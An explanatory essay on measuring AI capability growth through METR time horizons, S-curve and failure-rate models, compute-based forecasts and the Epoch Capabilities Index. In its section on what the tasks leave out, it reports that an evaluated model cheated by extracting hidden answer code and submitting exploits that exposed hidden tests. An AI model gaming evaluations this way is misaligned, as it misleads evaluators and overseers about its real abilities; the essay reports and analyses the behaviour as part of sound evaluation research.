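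A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knew the code would often need less time.

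### Doubling times and revisions

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter than Kwa and colleagues' seven months, and they depend heavily on the starting date. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and for 2025 up to that point. METR then enlarged its task set and published new estimates in January 2026 as Time Horizon 1.1.

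| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

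The fastest of these rates is the least certain because it is based on only two years of models. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong analysis, estimates from the same data that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

METR enlarged the collection because its tasks were becoming too short to measure newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Enlarging the collection changed the values for models already measured. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted constants from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is about a month's growth at the fastest rate in the table.

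The newest values are close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

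### What the tasks leave out

Cheating can make the result uncertain even when a model does fail. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out, and each choice gives a different horizon. METR concluded that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

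The tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, whereas real work often involves other people and unstated requirements. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

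In November 2026, METR published results from a collection that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

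Data from inside AI companies raise the same doubt. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts that extend METR's chart with figures for real research tasks at OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than those forecasts implied. These figures are better evidence about the use of AI at work than benchmark results are. But employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may hand over harder ones as it improves, which would make progress look slower than it is.

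### Is human time a good ruler?

The time-horizon method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their fuller model, the chance *p* that an AI completes a task follows

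*ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − b · θ*

where *a* represents the AI's ability, *θ* is the difficulty of the task and *b* is the same for every AI. The average difficulty at each human time follows a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend. Individual tasks, and families of similar tasks, can be harder or easier than the average.

The spline was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons that changed most were those of models from GPT-4's era, which METR had estimated at between 2 and 15 minutes.

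Nguyen and Fithian checked their method by repeatedly fitting it to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. It beat a version of METR's logistic method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. For most individual AIs, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The growth is still exponential in this reanalysis. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the trend. Their curves nearly coincide with the logistic one for the strongest models. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, also match METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore represent ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than a day, and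 that a method that assumes a straight line would not detect this.

Errors in the human times are another possible problem. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few successful human attempts to measure a time, so it used an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were taken into account. An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, while one that affects all tasks equally would only move every model up or down together. Errors could grow with task length if, for example, METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

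### The case for an S-curve

In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the same data support a slowdown equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had reported that an S-curve put that point far in the future.

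The two fits differ partly because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while Kwa and colleagues minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold error on a horizon of a few seconds. The early models, which supply most of the evidence for exponential growth, therefore have almost no influence on Ge and colleagues' fit.

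The S-curve also fits past data better for reasons other than its shape. It has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured both errors in minutes, the scale on which they had fitted only the S-curve. They concede that this comparison is unfair and that they had no held-out data.

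They also propose a model in which overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem at length before answering. The model has six constants, and a version built from exponentials had 14 times its error. The exponential version can match METR's single exponential almost exactly if its reasoning part shrinks to zero, yet its error was more than eight times METR's. That extra error must come from how they fitted the curves, so comparing the errors is little help in deciding which shape is right.

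#### The forecasts against later models

Later measurements count against the simple S-curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. The curve therefore passed through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point. An S-curve of this type is at half its ceiling at that point, so the ceiling was only about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. METR published that value in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper.

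The two-part model has lasted longer because its predictions are for later dates. It puts the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. Both the projection and the exponential were too low well before that date. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives about six and a half hours by February 2026, when METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's November report of continued exponential growth on some tasks is also evidence against the levelling off, although a change of tasks makes the old and new values hard to compare.

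Ge and colleagues described their model as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a rigorous forecast. The model also includes the idea that several technologies can together produce years of nearly exponential growth even though each one levels off, as long as a new one arrives before the last is exhausted. The failed S-curve does not refute this idea. If progress works this way, it will continue only with further breakthroughs, and we can't tell from the past curve whether they will come.

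### Does a constant failure rate explain the horizon?

None of these curves explains why longer tasks are harder for an agent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents more often fail at stringing many actions together than at the single steps. The philosopher Toby Ord turned this into a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If *λ* is that rate, the chance of reaching the end of a task of length *t* is

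*p = e^(−λt)*

This is the same law as radioactive decay. If an agent's 50% horizon is *h*, its success rate is a half at *h*, a quarter at 2*h* and an eighth at 3*h*. Its 80% horizon is then *h* × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. METR estimates both horizons, so the model can be tested by comparing their ratio with this prediction.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
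|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is too high for all three AI models, by a factor of 3.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. The simplest form of the failure-rate model, which assumes one rate for every task, is wrong.

#### What could produce the gap

The logistic curve has a different shape from radioactive decay, so fitting it introduces some error. If decay were exactly right for every task, a logistic curve matched to it on very short tasks would give a ratio of 0.25 between the 80% and 50% horizons, and one matched around the 50% point would give 0.37. For Claude Opus 4.5, these ratios imply 80% horizons of 72 and 106 minutes, both far above the estimated 27. The error can be larger if some short tasks are faulty. The curve has only one slope,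 so a few failures on tasks that the model should easily complete will flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon.

Differences between tasks are probably a larger cause. Two tasks that each take a person two hours may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If a single failure rate applied to all of these tasks, nearly all of them would have shown a mix of successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that the logistic method implies.

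A calculation shows how much this variation could matter. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate, and the rates across tasks follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. The average chance of success is then

*p = (1 + ct)^(−k)*

where *c* is a constant and a smaller *k* means that tasks differ more. If *k* is 1, this is exactly a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*, and the ratio of the horizons is 0.25. If *k* is ¼, the standard deviation of the failure rates is twice their mean and the ratio is 0.096, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. Variation in difficulty could therefore account for nearly the whole gap.

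The calculation makes a constant failure rate consistent with the data, but it also makes the model harder to refute, because one can choose *k* to match almost any ratio below 0.32. A reliable measurement above 0.32 would still refute the model, since variation between tasks cannot raise the ratio past that value. The ratio also fell from 0.22 for o3 to 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the model does not explain why tasks should differ more for the newer agent. A better test would record when agents make their fatal mistakes during many attempts at the same long task. If the rate is constant, an agent that gets through the first hour without a fatal mistake will be as likely to make one in the second hour as it was in the first.

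#### From fewer mistakes to longer tasks

Even a correct account of how agents fail within a task would not by itself explain why the horizon grows exponentially over the years. In Ord's model, the horizon is 0.69/*λ*, where *λ* is the failure rate, so the horizon doubles whenever the failure rate halves. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and at 99.5% that rises to about 138 steps. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who showed how such small gains in accuracy can compound into exponential growth in task length. The horizon will grow exponentially if the failure rate falls by the same proportion each year, but that steady fall would itself need an explanation.

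Training data could be one factor that limits how fast horizons grow. Developers improve agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a ten-hour task costs more to build and check than a ten-minute one. If the supply of such tasks is the limit, horizons should grow more slowly when longer training tasks become too expensive, even if compute continues to grow. Compute is the other obvious candidate, and researchers have modeled its role in detail.

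### Does the horizon grow with compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two observations. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizon grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did the compute that OpenAI used for research and training. Their model connects the two as follows:

1. The horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*. If *γ* is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in this product, then growth of *Y* = *γ* · (growth of *C* + growth of *A*).
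2. Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute *E*. The yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*^(1−*β*) · *E*^*λ*, where *λ* sets how much additional experiments help and *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. These constants are unrelated to those in the earlier formulas.
3. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(−*β*) · *E*^*λ*. This rate is steady only if the rise in *E* exactly offsets the rise in *A*, so growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) · growth of *E*.
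4. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. Substituting into the first step gives

*growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute*

If *γ* is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share their algorithms. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model's compute was divided between size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited. It covers two families, they inferred the Qwen horizons from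 other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models.

Under OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay is 7 years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. If the gains from compute shrink with scale, the delay for a one-week task at 50% is also 7 years, compared with 2 years in the main forecast.

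#### The assumptions behind the delay

The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers makes little difference in Whitfill and colleagues' calculation, because halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Omitting AI researchers matters more, because the proportionality fails if AI systems can speed up research without a matching rise in compute. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model excludes progress driven by software alone.

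Recent growth is hard to reconcile with the model, which assumes a fixed ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and compute. Time Horizon 1.1 implies that horizons have grown more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole series, but frontier training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. OpenAI's total compute also stays near a straight line in Whitfill and colleagues' own series. The ratio therefore seems to have changed, and the 7-year delay depends on it.

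### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a second measure of the acceleration. It uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, who also employed it to estimate algorithmic progress. Each model has a capability *c*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*. The expected score is

*score = 1 / [1 + e^(−s(c − d))]*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates capabilities and difficulties together from published scores, so two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be placed on the same scale if other models were tested on both benchmarks. GPT-2 and a current model, for example, have no useful benchmark in common, because GPT-2 would score near zero on any test that still challenges the current model.

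The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Nguyen and Fithian observe that the index can combine many more benchmarks than METR's chart, but that its scores are harder to interpret than task lengths in minutes.

Lewis (2026) makes a stronger objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Saying that progress has sped up requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. He argues that neither an index nor a time horizon has this property. Stretching one part of the scale would make progress there look faster without changing the models' order. The formula above does fix the spacing of the index, but only if scores follow that shape. The flat region in METR's data shows that such assumptions can fail over part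 of a range.

#### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the best scores on the index and found that they met in April 2024. The best scores rose about 90% faster after that date, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8 before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster rate has lasted.

Reasoning training is the leading explanation. In this form of reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, and reward the reasoning that leads to correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024.

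The pattern across subjects supports this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual data without external tools, a kind of work that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at. But the WeirdML V2 results cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up in them.

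The timing fits less well, since the break comes five months before o1-preview. But the fitted date of a break can easily be off by several months, and companies use new methods internally before they release anything. Other things also changed in 2024, including the quality of training data, and the date of the break isn't enough to separate their effects.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* uses the same explanation to argue that progress should return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning and could increase it much faster than total compute. That extra growth has to stop once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the compute.

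#### A further acceleration at Anthropic

Evidence from Anthropic, by contrast, suggests that progress has sped up. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated this share at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

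Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after. The models Anthropic has not released make that reading hard to defend.

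If METR is right, the rise since April 2024 contains at least two accelerations with different causes, and a single line fitted to it would hide the change. Reasoning training may still have caused the earlier acceleration, but continued fast growth in 2026 can't confirm this, because AI assistance could have become the main cause of growth as the gains from reasoning training shrank.

#### What would confirm the cause

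A company could test the reasoning explanation directly by training copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and measuring each copy on the index, with everything else, including the date, kept the same. An extra 7 points a year from April 2024 to December 2025 adds up to about 12 points. If the explanation is right, a leading model from the end of 2025 should therefore score about 12 points higher than a copy without the reasoning training. A difference of 3 points would mean that something else caused most of the acceleration.

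Researchers outside the companies could run a weaker test on released models. If reasoning training is the cause, models without it should have kept improving at about 8 points a year after April 2024. The gap between models with and without it should also be widest on tasks whose answers a program can check, and close to zero where success depends on judgment.
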